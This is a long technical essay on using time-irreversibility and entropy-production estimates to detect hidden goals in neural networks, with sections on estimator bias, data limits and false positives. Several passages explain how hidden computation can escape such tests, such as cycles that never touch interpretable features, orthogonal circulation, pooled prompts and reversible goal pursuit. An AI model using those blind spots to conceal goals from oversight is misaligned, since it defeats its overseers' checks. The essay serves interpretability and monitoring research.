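A record can be identical forwards and backwards and still be impossible for a reversible system to produce. In a reversible Markov process whose variables keep their values when time is reversed (velocities, for example, change sign), every autocorrelation is a sum of decaying exponentials with positive weights. The fast parts die out first, so the decay can only slow down. For a = b = 1, the autocorrelation of x is

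C(t) = D(3 + t)e^(−t) / 2.

Its decay rate, (2 + t)/(3 + t), rises from 2/3 towards 1, so no such reversible process could have produced this record, however many hidden variables it had.

Some driven systems don't leave this sign. Lucente and colleagues give two linear systems, one at equilibrium and the other producing 0.12 nats of entropy per unit time, in which the visible variable has the same autocorrelation. No analysis of that variable alone could tell the two systems apart without perturbing them.

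Di Terlizzi (2025), in *Force-free kinetic inference of entropy production*, uses the curvature of the autocorrelation just after zero delay to obtain a bound,

σ ≥ −C″(0) / D.

The bound applies even to Gaussian data, but it assumes that the motion has no inertia and that the noise in each variable is independent. For the hidden target it gives −0.5, which is uninformative. If the target's noise strength is four times that of x, the true value is 2 nats per unit time and the bound is 1. In a model of hair bundles, the bound recovered roughly half the entropy production where the system was most active.

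The lengths of stays in a merged state can reveal driving in a similar way. In a reversible network, their distribution is also a sum of decaying exponentials with positive weights. With B and C merged in the three-state ring and p = 2 and q = 1, the decay rate of the probability density rises from 0.75 to 1.59, which such a sum cannot do. Something must therefore drive the ring, although the record is reversible.

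Aznagulov (2026), in *Thermodynamic Realizability of Hidden Markov Processes*, turns the discrepancy into a lower bound:

σ ≥ 4r × D(f‖nearest allowed distribution).

Here r is the number of visits to the merged state per unit time, f is the observed distribution of stay lengths, and the allowed distributions are those a reversible network could produce. The bound holds for any finite number of hidden states. Aznagulov had conjectured that, for one time-symmetric record, networks with enough hidden states could bring entropy production arbitrarily close to zero. The new bound disproved this, because it implies that every network that generates this record produces at least 0.1025 nats per unit time.

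The difference can be hard to measure. When Lucente and colleagues merged states in four-state and five-state rings, even rings that turned only one way had distributions of stay lengths not very different from those at equilibrium.

### Cycles that never affect the visible part

Some hidden driving leaves no sign of any kind. In Chowdhury (2026), in *Hidden kinetic correlations control collective phases of entropy-conditioned histories*, visible two-state variables flip at random while hidden three-state cycles turn beside them. The visible states can speed up or slow down the hidden cycles, but the cycles never change the visible states or their flip rates. Each hidden cycle produces

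2rA sinh(A/2)

nats per unit time, where r sets its pace and A is the log ratio of its forward and backward rates. With r = 1 and A = 2 this is 4.7 nats, and with A = 4 it is 29. The visible record has exactly the same statistics in both cases, so collecting more data would not help.

The analogue in a neural network is computation that reads the interpretable features but does not write to them. It could still affect the output through other activations, but a researcher who tested only the interpretable features would miss it.

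A cycle inside a merged state can be equally invisible. Suppose three states on a driven ring share one label, and the rates of entering and leaving are the same for all three. The time the system spends under that label then does not depend on the ring's speed or direction. "Uninterpreted" could be such a label, because it covers every pattern in the unread activations.

Hidden variables can also act on the visible one and still conceal a circulation. In a motor model from Taye, two hidden phases push on one observed coordinate. Increasing the drive on one phase by δ and reducing it on the other by δ leaves their combined effect unchanged. With the motor's average velocity at zero, the total entropy production is

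0.47342 + δ²

in the model's units, while every statistic of the observed coordinate stays the same for all δ. Taye calls the extra circulation orthogonal, because it runs in a direction that the observed coordinate does not register.

In this model, each additional observed coordinate removes at most one direction in which hidden circulation could go unnoticed. If a similar count applied to activations, ten readable features in a network of width 4,096 would leave at least 4,086 such directions.

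### Slow sampling, pooled inputs and noisy detectors

Even when every state is visible, an observer who looks too rarely can miss the driving. The three-state ring with p = 2 and q = 1 averages three jumps and produces 0.693 nats of entropy per unit time. An observer who records its state every 0.1 time units would measure 0.34 nats per unit time. This falls to 0.017 at intervals of 0.5 and to 0.0003 at intervals of 1, because successive readings become almost independent.

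Recording one layer of a language model once per token misses whatever happens in the other layers between readings. Recording an agent once per step misses everything the model computes within that step. Ghosal and Bisker cite a study in which measured irreversibility rose and fell as the interval between readings changed, so measuring at one interval may not be enough to tell whether hidden driving is present.

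Pooling prompts whose currents run in opposite directions can also hide the driving. If half of the prompts make readable features go round the ring with p = 2 and q = 1, and the other half swap the two rates, reversing the pooled data just exchanges the two halves, so the pooled entropy production is exactly zero, although it is 0.693 for either half. Labelling each prompt by type restores the full value. This is easy if the researcher knows which property of the prompt matters, but difficult if the relevant switch is itself an uninterpreted activation.

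Nguyen (2026), in *Finite Measured Entropy Production Does Not Imply Finite Microscopic Irreversibility*, shows that an imperfect detector can hide infinite entropy production. In the example, a quantum oscillator emits photons into surroundings at absolute zero. It can't absorb photons back, so the reverse of an emission has zero probability and the microscopic entropy production is infinite. The photon counter has a 5% chance of a false click in each time bin and is out of action a fifth of the time, and the entropy production measured from its record is only about 0.083 nats per bin.

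This number is finite because of the false clicks. A counter that missed some photons but never clicked falsely would still register events that have no reverse, so its result would be infinite. As the false-click rate approaches zero, the measured value grows without limit. A transformer's exact hidden states have infinite entropy production along the token axis, but features that misfire at random could make the measured value finite. That value would partly reflect how often the features misfire.

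### Perturbing the system

Ghosal and Bisker distinguish non-invasive tests, which only observe a system, from invasive ones, which also measure its response to a disturbance. The hidden target shows what a disturbance can add. At equilibrium, a system recovers from a small push in the same way as from its own fluctuations. The fraction of a push remaining after time t is then −C′(t)/D, which for a = b = 1 would be

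(1 + t/2)e^(−t).

After a push, x returns as e^(−t), because pushing x does not move the target. After two time units, 14% of the push remains, instead of the 27% predicted from the autocorrelation. The natural fluctuations of x last longer because the target also wanders.

The Harada–Sasa relation converts this mismatch into entropy production. In the form Taye uses, with the units chosen to match the hidden-target equations, the contribution of x is

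(1/D) ∫ [S(ω) − 2D Re R(ω)] dω/2π,

where S is the spectrum of the velocity of x and R is the velocity's response to a small push at frequency ω. For the hidden target, the bracket equals 2Da²ω² / [(ω² + a²)(ω² + b²)], and the integral gives a²/(a + b). Passive observation of x finds zero, while pushing x and watching only x recovers the full amount.

This measurement works because the irreversible exchange in the example passes through x. It can't detect Taye's orthogonal circulation, and it would miss Chowdhury's cycles because they don't affect the visible variables.

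In a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same random numbers and add a small vector to the activations in one run. The difference between the runs is the response to the added vector, whereas a biologist usually has to average over many noisy repetitions to measure a response. Entropy production is harder to obtain because the Harada–Sasa relation also requires the noise strength, which is hard to estimate for a few readable features.

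An experiment can also reveal the one-way influence more directly, without any time-reversal statistics. In the example, pushing y moves x, but pushing x does not move y. A researcher who already suspects a particular direction in the unread activations should probably start with this experiment. Passive tests are more useful when there are thousands of candidate directions and no reason to prefer one.

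Lucente and colleagues suggest an intermediate approach for cases where direct pushes are impossible. They compare recordings made before and after a change in the noise acting on the visible variable. In 40 simulated repetitions on the driven system with a true value of 0.12, the method gave 0.115 ± 0.015. The method requires a change that affects only the noise. Changing a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of tokens is, does not meet this requirement, because different tokens also change everything the network computes from them.

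### What a zero reading permits one to say

If an estimate is zero within its error, the chosen features showed no detectable irreversibility on those inputs at that time step. This places no upper limit on irreversibility in the unread activations. It also doesn't rule out a hidden goal, because a system can pursue a goal reversibly, in which case even reading every activation would reveal no irreversibility.

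A researcher could make a result of zero more informative by adding a hidden target of known strength to a copy of the network and running the same test on the same features. A zero on the original network would then be evidence against steering of a similar form and strength, but only if the test detects the added target in the copy.

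## How much data and how many dimensions the estimators can handle

The lower bounds described so far hold for exact probabilities. Researchers have only counts from a finite recording, and applying the same formulas to those counts can give a value well above the true entropy production.

### Why counting overestimates irreversibility

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Suppose a reversible network with many states jumps from A to B about 50 times during a recording, and from B to A equally often on average. Chance will typically produce something like 55 jumps one way and 45 the other. This pair then contributes

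(55 − 45) × ln(55/45) = 2.0 nats

to the recording's total, although its true contribution is zero. Counts of 45 and 55 would contribute the same amount. Since no term in the sum can be negative, errors on different pairs never cancel.

Because currents run in loops, the errors on different pairs are not independent. In a long recording of a reversible chain, the average excess is 2 nats per independent loop. If every transition between K states is possible, there are (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 independent loops. Over 100,000 tokens, eight states give 21 loops and an excess of only 0.0004 nats per token, while 100 states give 4,851 loops and an excess of about 0.1 nats per token, which a researcher could easily mistake for real irreversibility.

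Ghosal and Bisker divided one variable of their hair-bundle model into three to seven states and found that finer divisions gave a tighter bound. But finer divisions also leave fewer observations of each transition, which works against the usual advice to observe in more detail.

### Transitions that never happen in reverse

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 jumps from A to B and none from B to A. The plug-in estimate is infinite. A common solution is to add a small number to both counts, but the estimate then depends on the number added. With these counts, adding 1 gives a log ratio of ln(1001/1) = 6.9, adding 0.5 gives ln(1000.5/0.5) = 7.6, and adding 0.01 gives 11.5.

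*Effective estimation of entropy production with lacking data* (Baiesi, Nishiyama and Falasco, 2023) describes two more principled corrections. One assumes the unseen transition happens about once per recording. The other, derived from a Bayesian argument, adjusts that figure by the ratio of the times spent in the two states. If the system spends ten times as long in one state as in the other, the choice of correction shifts the log ratio by 2.3.

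If reverse jumps occur independently, observing none rules out an expected count above 3 with 95% confidence. If we treat the forward count of 1000 as exact, the log ratio of forward to reverse jumps is therefore at least ln(1000/3), or about 5.8, but the data give no upper limit.

Corrected estimates can also be too low, because the true reverse rate may be far below one per recording. In a four-state model, Baiesi and colleagues found that the corrected plug-in estimate departed from the true value as the driving grew stronger. Under very strong driving, a lower bound of their own was closer. When every observed transition is one-way, this bound is

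σ ≥ κ ln(κt),

where κ is the number of jumps per unit time and t is the length of the recording. For 1,000 jumps it gives 6.9 nats per jump. The formula assumes that all the unseen reverse transitions together have a rate of about 1/t, so it too depends on an assumption about events that nobody observed.

With finite data, the estimators can therefore overestimate weak irreversibility and underestimate strong irreversibility. Both errors would make a network with a planted goal look more like its goal-free twin.

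### The logarithmic limit

A better algorithm can't remove this problem without further assumptions. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on any method that estimates a lower bound on a divergence from N samples. If the bound is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the distributions are, it must be below ln N at least 96% of the time, however large the true divergence is. The limit holds even when one of the two distributions is known exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates it for the case where both are known only from samples.

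The proof adapts easily to time reversal. For any process, we can define a second one that generates the same trajectories but reverses each one with probability 1/N. In the second process, no trajectory can be more than N − 1 times as probable as its reverse, so the divergence is less than ln N. A sample of N trajectories from the second process has about a 37% chance of containing no reversed ones, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the first. A method that often reported a divergence above ln N for the first process would therefore wrongly report one too often for the second.

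With a million independent trajectories, the most anyone can certify is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats per trajectory. The three-state ring with p = 2 and q = 1 produces that much in 20 time units. If each trajectory is 1,000 tokens long, the limit is 0.014 nats per token. Certifying 100 nats per trajectory would take about 10⁴³ trajectories.

Assumptions about the process can raise the limit. For example, if it is a stationary first-order Markov chain, a researcher can estimate the divergence for one step and multiply by the number of steps, so a million independent transitions could support up to 13.8 nats per step. But the result then depends on the Markov assumption, which is doubtful for merged activations. The limit does not apply to methods that compare the probabilities a language model assigns to a text and its reversal, because the model supplies those probabilities directly.

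The limit is on how much irreversibility a researcher can certify. Detecting that some exists can take very little data. If a process is reversible, the chance that a score fixed in advance favours the forward direction in all of 20 independent trajectories is about one in a million.

### Neural estimators

When there are too many states to count, a researcher can train a neural network to recognise the direction of time. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2020), in *Learning entropy production via neural networks*, give their network two successive states, s and s′. Its output f(s, s′) changes sign when the states swap places. Training maximises the average of

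f − e^(−f)

over the observed steps. With unlimited data, the best f is the log ratio of the forward and reverse frequencies, and its average is the entropy production per step.

On chains of beads joined by springs and held at different temperatures, the estimator's errors exceeded 10% for chains of 64 and 128 beads. Another test used a particle that moves between three positions under a hidden force that switches on and off. There are 43 million possible sequences of 16 steps, nearly as many as the 50 million steps in the recording, and directly counting how often each sequence occurs failed at that length. A recurrent version of the estimator handled sequences of up to 128 steps.

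Flexible networks also fit noise in the training data. In a smaller test with five beads, the estimate on the training data kept rising as training continued. Kim and colleagues got close to the true value by stopping when the objective peaked on separate test data. Stopping early did not help with the particle when the force was so strong that one reverse transition never appeared in a million steps. The estimate diverged, as the plug-in estimate would.

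In *Identifying nonequilibrium degrees of freedom in high-dimensional stochastic systems*, Ji, Raj and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary classifier to tell forward steps from reversed ones using only a few learned coordinates. For 16 beads with one pattern of temperatures, two of these coordinates accounted for 25% of the entropy production. The two directions with the largest variance, which researchers often plot by default, were less informative.

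They also applied the method to a deterministic model of waves, whose true entropy production is infinite. The method still returned finite estimates, which in the chaotic regime were larger when the classifier was given more coordinates. A finite estimate from a transformer's exact hidden states would likewise depend on the estimator and the amount of data.

### Optimised short-time currents

In *Estimating entropy production by machine learning of short-time fluctuating currents*, Otsubo, Ito and colleagues (2020) build on the uncertainty relation by searching for the current with the highest ratio of squared mean to variance over very short intervals. They prove that this current gives the exact entropy production for a continuous diffusion. For processes that jump between states, it generally gives only a lower bound.

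If researchers choose the current and evaluate it on the same recording, the estimate tends to be far too high. Otsubo and colleagues therefore choose the current using the first half of the recording and evaluate it on the second. In one run with two beads and a million data points, three versions of the method recovered 72%, 86% and 100% of the true value. They warn that even the estimate from the second half often exceeds the true value when the recording is short, partly because the two halves are correlated and partly because the estimate is the highest point of a fluctuating curve.

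Their largest test had 15 beads. Some versions of the method divide each axis into bins, and the number of parameters then grows exponentially with the number of variables. With two bins per axis, five variables need 160 parameters and 20 variables need 21 million.

*Estimating time-dependent entropy production from non-equilibrium trajectories* (Otsubo, Manikandan and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to non-stationary processes. This could suit a noisy model fitted to a network's layers, where the rule changes at every step.

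### The maximum-entropy method

Aguilera and colleagues ask the researcher to choose a list of observables, such as the correlation between one unit now and another a moment later. Their method finds the smallest divergence consistent with the observables' averages in the forward and reversed data. For a stationary process and observables that change sign under time reversal, this is the maximum of

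average of f − ln(average of e^(−f)),

where f is a weighted sum of the observables. The problem has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution, as it can with a neural network.

The method was tested on a simulated network of 1,000 two-valued units, each influenced by about six others, with a billion recorded transitions. It needs about a million weights, while a direct estimate would involve more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities. Its bound on entropy production was close to the true value even under strong driving. For each pair of units, the weights also recovered the difference between their influences on each other, with an R² of 0.98.

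The simulation suited the method because the chosen observables matched the form of the interactions. It also changed only one unit at a time, so the researchers could split the problem into 1,000 smaller ones with about a million transitions each. In a transformer, all the activations change together, and nobody knows the right observables in advance.

The recordings from 81 mice are a more realistic guide. Each hour-long condition gave about 360,000 time bins. Recording 200 neurons gives 19,900 pairwise observables, so the training data contain only about 13 bins per weight. For this kind of fit, the excess on training data is about 2 nats per weight, as it was for each loop. Even a reversible brain would therefore appear to produce about 0.16 nats per bin if the researchers evaluated the fit on its own training data.

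To avoid this, Aguilera and colleagues trained on 70% of the data, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and reported the result on the remaining 10%. They also stopped training if an estimate exceeded the logarithm of the number of samples. They split the data randomly, so neighbouring 10-millisecond bins, which are correlated, can end up in different sets. Splitting the data into separate blocks of time would be safer.

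The estimated entropy production grew faster than linearly with the number of neurons, so an estimate from a small sample can't be scaled up to a larger population.

### Which values remain lower bounds on held-out data

Testing on new data protects against overfitting, but it does not make every estimate a lower bound. In the earlier ring example, there is one jump per step, with a 90% chance of going clockwise, and the true entropy production is 1.76 nats per step. The correct f is ln 9 for a clockwise jump and −ln 9 for an anticlockwise one. An overconfident estimator might output twice these values.

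| Value calculated from exact averages | Correct f | f twice too large |
|---|---|---|
| Average of f | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| Objective of Kim and colleagues, plus one | 1.76 | −3.60 |
| Formula of Aguilera and colleagues | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Ratio of Otsubo and colleagues, corrected for discrete steps | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Both Kim and colleagues and Ji and colleagues report the average of f as their estimate, but it is not a lower bound. The other three values are lower bounds for any f fixed before the researcher looks at the held-out data. A researcher can still get a valid bound from a classifier trained by Ji and colleagues' method by putting its output into the formula for one of those three values.

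The last row uses the earlier correction for discrete steps, which is negligible over very short intervals but not over whole tokens.

These guarantees apply to exact averages. Rare reverse transitions can dominate the average of e^(−f), and a held-out sample may contain none of them. McAllester and Stratos point out that a high-confidence bound has to allow for such unseen events, so the ln N limit applies again.

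### What goes wrong at the width of a language model

Splitting each activation in a layer of width 4,096 into "high" and "low" would give about 10¹²³³ boxes, so no realistic dataset would contain two visits to the same box. Even twenty activations give about a million boxes and about a trillion possible transitions between them.

Methods that average over nearby points have the same difficulty. If the activations were independent Gaussian variables, the nearest of a million points would be only about 5% closer than a typical one. Real activations are correlated and probably vary in far fewer directions, which makes the problem less extreme. But a researcher would have to find those directions, and the ones with the most variance may not be the ones that carry the current.

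Fitting all 8.4 million pairs of activations at once is no easier. With a million tokens, the fit has more weights than data points and can make noise look perfectly irreversible. Even with 100 million independent tokens, a reversible process would appear to produce nearly 0.2 nats of entropy per token on the training data.

However, tokens from the same document are not independent. If the correlation between successive values of a measured current is 0.95 and decays geometrically, a million tokens estimate the current's average about as precisely as 26,000 independent ones. The logarithmic limit falls only from 13.8 to 10.2, but the standard error is six times as large as it would be if the tokens were independent.

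Choosing what to measure after looking at the data can also produce false positives. If a researcher tests all 8.4 million pairs at the 5% level, about 420,000 will look significant in a reversible network. The most extreme pair's estimate will typically be more than five standard errors from zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence of irreversibility if that pair were reported alone.

Correcting for that many tests can require only roughly eight times as much data as a single test, though. A valid correction raises the threshold from 2 standard errors to about 5.8. By the uncertainty relation, a current can be expected to reach z standard errors only if the recording produces at least 2z² nats in total, which is 8 nats for a single test and 67 for the full search. The eightfold figure assumes the best case, in which a single pair carries nearly all the irreversibility. If the same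 amount is spread thinly over thousands of pairs, testing them separately may find nothing.

Using one standard statistic for every network would avoid the search for a suitable one but could miss irreversibility. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher (2025), in *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach*, tried more than 6,000 statistics on simulated data from 15 reversible and 20 irreversible systems. A well-chosen statistic could identify each irreversible system, but no single statistic worked for all of them.

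### A sound procedure

The researcher should divide the data into three parts by document, so that no text appears in more than one part. The researcher uses the first part to choose features, projections and bins and to train the estimator, and the second to decide when to stop training. The researcher then fixes every choice and evaluates the result once on the third part. A comparison between a network and its twin should use the same number of documents and the same kind of estimator for each, because the bias depends on both.

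The result needs to be compared with a reversible surrogate, which is artificial data that resemble the real data but have no direction in time. Shuffling all the tokens is a poor way to make one because it also destroys the correlations within each document, which can make chance fluctuations look smaller than they are.

Reversing each held-out document with probability one half is better because it preserves the correlations and, if the process is reversible, gives a surrogate with exactly the same statistics as the original. It also takes little compute, because f changes sign under reversal and each reversed document contributes its total with the opposite sign. If 9 out of 999 surrogates score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

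For a single long recording, which has no separate documents to reverse, the researcher can average the counts for each pair of opposite transitions and simulate a reversible chain of the same length from the averaged counts. Repeating the whole analysis, including any training, on many such simulations shows how much irreversibility the method detects when there is none. The simulations keep only first-order memory, so they may understate the noise if the real process has longer memory.

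When testing several layers or features, the researcher can reverse the same documents in every test and record each surrogate's highest standardised score across the tests. Comparing the highest real score with these surrogate scores corrects for the number of tests and accounts for correlations between them.

The estimate needs a confidence interval, which the researcher can get by resampling whole held-out documents. The lower end matters most, because unseen reverse transitions could make the true value arbitrarily large. If the lower end is above ln N, where N is the number of independent samples, the result depends on assumptions about the process, which the researcher should state.

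## False positives from inputs, transients and measurement choices

In this section, a false positive is any result that a researcher would wrongly take as a sign of hidden driving, even if the statistics are correct. Surrogates and held-out data guard against irreversibility that arises by chance, but not against real irreversibility with an ordinary cause, and every language model has several such causes.

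### Inputs with a direction of their own

A network that tracks its input can inherit the input's direction in time. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations that video encoders produce from clips, to tell whether each clip was playing forwards or backwards. For two encoders that model motion across frames, the probes were right 85.0% and 88.8% of the time, close to the human score of 89.2%. For three encoders that mainly process frames individually, they scored between 49.5% and 50.7%, no better than guessing.

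These encoders differ in how well they represent motion, a difference unrelated to hidden goals. The probes compared activations from a clip with activations from the reversed clip, whereas an irreversibility test reverses the activations themselves. The experiment shows that the activations carry information about whether the clip played forward or backward, but it doesn't measure their entropy production.

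Text also has a direction. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained pairs of identical models, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. In English, the average loss was 2.88 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. In French, the difference was 2.65%.

Such small gaps measure how much harder reversed text is to learn, so they do not show that text is nearly reversible. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* points out that the entropy rate, which sets the lowest achievable loss, is the same in both directions. Reversing the three-state ring with p = 2 and q = 1 only swaps the two rates, so both directions are equally easy to learn, yet the ring produces 0.693 nats of entropy per unit time. Grammar also makes reversed text improbable, which is a problem for measurements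 on GPT-2.

Music is often irreversible as well. *The arrow of time across five centuries of classical music* (González-Espinoza, Martínez-Mekler and Lacasa, 2020) analysed 8,856 pieces and found only about 30% compatible with reversibility. The threshold was lenient, since a piece counted as irreversible if it scored more than one standard deviation above shuffled versions of itself. If the scores are roughly normal, about 16% of reversible pieces would pass that threshold by chance. Even so, at most about 36% of the pieces could be reversible, since the test would classify about 84% of reversible pieces correctly and it classified only 30% of all pieces as reversible.

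The obvious control is an input with no direction in time, like the Brownian bar in the retina experiments. With either the bar or a movie of natural scenes, about two-thirds of randomly chosen groups of five neurons were significantly irreversible. According to *Decomposing the local arrow of time in interacting systems*, these groups were more irreversible with the bar. A researcher therefore can't find a network's own contribution by subtracting the input's irreversibility from that of the activations.

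### Order imposed by the architecture

Causal attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so some features will store copies of past inputs. A fading memory can create irreversibility, as with the meter attached to the Geiger counter, and so can plain copying. Suppose an input feature x flips between two values at random, once per unit time on average. A second feature z copies x at random moments, also once per unit time on average, but takes the wrong value with probability e. The pair then produces

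σ = [(1 − 2e)/3] × ln [(1 − e)/e]

nats per unit time, although x alone is perfectly reversible. With an error rate of 10% this is 0.59, and with an error rate of 1% it is 1.50. The retina paper simulates a similar system in discrete time and also finds that irreversibility increases with the accuracy of the copy. A more capable network could therefore score higher simply because it remembers its input better.

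Position signals can add a rotation that doesn't depend on the text. The original transformer marked each token's position by adding sine and cosine waves to its activations. A pair of these waves that repeats every four tokens moves through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), always in that order. Subtracting each position's average activation over many texts removes the added waves but not the effect of position on attention.

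Researchers can roughly check for both effects using an untrained copy of the network with random weights. It has the same causal attention and position signals but none of the learned computation. This copy can't provide a precise baseline because training changes activations so much. Researchers still have to rely on matched networks for measurements across layers, which all have different weights.

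### Transients

A system that is settling down looks irreversible even if nothing keeps driving it, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

Suppose a feature switches between states A and B with probability 0.1 per token in either direction. With only two states there is no loop, so the stationary process satisfies detailed balance. But suppose every response starts in A, perhaps because every prompt ends with the same instruction. In 1,000 responses of ten transitions each, the expected counts are about 723 switches from A to B and 277 from B to A. The plug-in estimate of irreversibility is then 0.043 nats per token, and collecting more responses of the same length would not reduce it.

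Longer responses do help, because the surplus is at most one switch per response. With 1,000 transitions per response, the estimate falls to about 0.000005 nats per token. Researchers can also discard the beginning of each recording. *Detection of time reversibility in time series by ordinal patterns analysis* drops the first 1,000 points of each simulated series. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher dropped the first 5,000 of 10,000 points for their discrete-time processes. For a language model, researchers would have to check that the activations have the same distribution early and late in the remaining text.

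If the merged activations form a Markov chain with fixed rates, counting closed loops avoids false positives from transients. By Kolmogorov's loop criterion, a chain that satisfies detailed balance and starts at A is equally likely to go A→B→C→A as A→C→B→A, whether or not it has reached its stationary state. A difference between these two counts is therefore evidence of sustained driving, whereas a surplus of A→B over B→A might come only from a transient.

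### Variables that change sign when time is reversed

Playing a film backwards reverses both the order of the frames and the direction of every velocity. To time-reverse a recording that includes velocities, the analyst must therefore change their signs as well as reverse the order.

A test for irreversibility can wrongly classify a weight on a spring as driven when it is in thermal equilibrium with the surrounding air. The weight's position increases whenever its velocity is positive, so it circulates clockwise on a plot with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis. If the test reverses only the order of the readings, the circulation becomes anticlockwise and the test gives a false positive. Reversing the sign of the velocity as well makes the circulation clockwise again, as expected at equilibrium.

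Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal equilibrium with generalized time-reversal symmetry*, show how much depends on this choice. Their example is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + noise

dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + noise,

with independent noise of strength 1 in each variable. If both variables keep their signs, the formula for two linear variables gives 2 nats per unit time. If x₂ is a momentum and changes sign, the same equations describe an oscillator at equilibrium, with zero entropy production. No amount of data on x₁ and x₂ could decide between these interpretations, because the data would be identical.

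The correct reversal may swap variables instead of changing their signs. In a predator-prey model with suitable units and growth rates, swapping the two variables reverses the motion. The swap must also leave the noise unchanged. In simulations, the entropy production computed with this reversal vanished when both variables had equal noise, but not when one had a fifth as much noise as the other.

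For two continuous variables, Lucente and colleagues provide a way to search for a suitable rule:

1. From the stationary distribution and the noise, calculate the average motion that an ordinary reversible process would have, and subtract it from the actual average motion.
2. If nothing remains, the process is reversible without any sign changes.
3. If something remains, check that it runs along contours of equal probability.
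4. If it does, look for a transformation that reverses this remaining motion and is compatible with the noise.

If the search fails, the process is not at equilibrium under any rule of this kind. If it succeeds, the process could be at equilibrium, but Lucente and colleagues stress that only a physical understanding of the variables can establish which rule actually applies.

Nobody has that understanding for uninterpreted activations. A feature that tracks how positive a text is would behave like a position, while one that tracks whether the text is becoming more positive would behave like a velocity. The activations are not labeled as one or the other, and many directions may mix the two. The search procedure also covers only two variables, while a layer may have thousands.

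A researcher could run reversed inputs through the network and see which features change sign. This might work for video, where many reversed clips still look natural, but reversed text is so unlike the training data that the result would be hard to interpret. Choosing the signs after seeing the data could hide real driving. The safest approach is to reverse only the order of the record for every network in the comparison, leaving the signs unchanged, and to treat the result as an asymmetry in the record that need not indicate driving.

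### Cut-offs, lags, pooling and projections

Researchers often turn a continuous activation into a label by choosing a cut-off, such as "on" above 0.5 and "off" below it. Depending on the cut-off, this can hide some or all of the irreversibility in a series, but it can't make a reversible series irreversible. *Irreversibility of symbolic time series* (Arola-Fernández and Lacasa, 2023) demonstrates this with the logistic map, a chaotic rule that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). The sequence of exact values is irreversible. A cut-off of 0.5 produces labels that are statistically identical to fair coin flips and therefore reversible, while a cut-off of 0.6 produces strongly irreversible ones.

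The effect is easy to calculate from the map's long-run distribution. If 1 means "above the cut-off", a cut-off of 0.5 makes 0011 and 1100 equally common, at 6.25% each. With a cut-off of 0.6, 0011 occurs about 3.8% of the time and 1100 only 0.6%. Two networks that follow the same rule could therefore appear to differ if the activations of one were shifted by 0.1. Placing the cut-off at the same percentile in each network prevents this, and trying several cut-offs shows whether the result depends on a particular one.

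Arola-Fernández and Lacasa also prove that sequences of one, two or three binary labels can never reveal irreversibility in a long series. For example, 001 can't occur twice without 100 occurring in between. They recommend using more than two labels when there is no clear reason to prefer a particular cut-off.

The choice of statistic can cause false alarms too. *Detection of time reversibility in time series by ordinal patterns analysis* tested a reversible linear process with a standard method that compares products of present and past values. This method wrongly detected irreversibility at two of the ten time lags, even after a correction for multiple testing. The paper's own method, which compares the rank order of successive values, did not. In Dalle Nogare and Fulcher's much larger comparison, the best single statistic was 89% accurate at separating reversible from irreversible series,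 while most were close to 50%. Researchers should check a statistic on reversible series with similar correlations before using it on a network.

A time lag between channels can make a reversible process look irreversible. Suppose one feature records the latest of a series of coin flips and another records the flip before it. The pair can move from (heads, tails) to (heads, heads) but not directly back, because the second feature always takes the first feature's previous value. The pair's entropy production is therefore infinite, even though the sequence of flips is statistically the same in reverse. Shifting the second feature by one token makes the two features identical and removes the asymmetry, so repeating a test with several shifts can reveal a fixed lag.

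Pooling contexts that always come in the same order can also produce a false positive. If a researcher joins many conversations end to end, the record passes from instructions to question to answer and back to instructions, so it appears to follow a loop even if the activations within each part are reversible. The researcher should analyse the parts separately and never count transitions from one conversation to the next.

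Dimension reduction can make a one-way sequence look like a rotation. Suppose three features switch on one after another, so that the state moves from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1) and stops. Once the average is subtracted, these points are the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane. A linear model that fits both steps exactly is a rotation by 120 degrees, so it predicts a return to the first corner, which never happens. Dimension reduction also produced a misleading rotation in an analysis of Pythia. Researchers can guard against this by checking whether the real trajectory ever returns and by running the whole analysis, including the choice of projection, on reversible surrogates.

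### Why a positive result may mean little

A flagged network is more likely to have a hidden goal when hidden goals are common and the test rarely flags ordinary networks. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 1,000 networks, 10 have a hidden goal and the test flags 9 of them.

| Share of the other 990 networks that the test flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged network has a hidden goal |
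|---|---|---|
| 67%, if ordinary processing is often irreversible | 660 | 1.3% |
| 5%, if only chance causes false alarms | 50 | 15% |
| 1%, with good controls for ordinary causes | 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

In the retina, 67% of neuron groups were irreversible even when the input was reversible. If AI networks had a similar false-positive rate, a positive result would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to only 1.3%. The usual 5% significance threshold would not prevent these false positives, because it limits only those due to chance.

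Collecting more data could produce more false positives. González-Espinoza and colleagues simulated a chaotic process and found that the evidence for irreversibility kept growing as the recording got longer. A long enough recording would therefore reveal even slight irreversibility from ordinary memory, and the test would flag nearly every network. To lower the false alarm rate, the researcher has to compare the network with an ordinary network instead of a reversible process.

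### Controls suited to neural networks

The averaged counts that produce a reversible surrogate can also produce reversible inputs. Using averaged counts of neighbouring token pairs generates text that has no direction but keeps some of the correlations shuffling would destroy. If the activations are still irreversible, the text's direction can't be the cause. However, the text will be gibberish and may not trigger the behaviour under investigation, so a lack of irreversibility would be weak evidence of how the network behaves on normal text.

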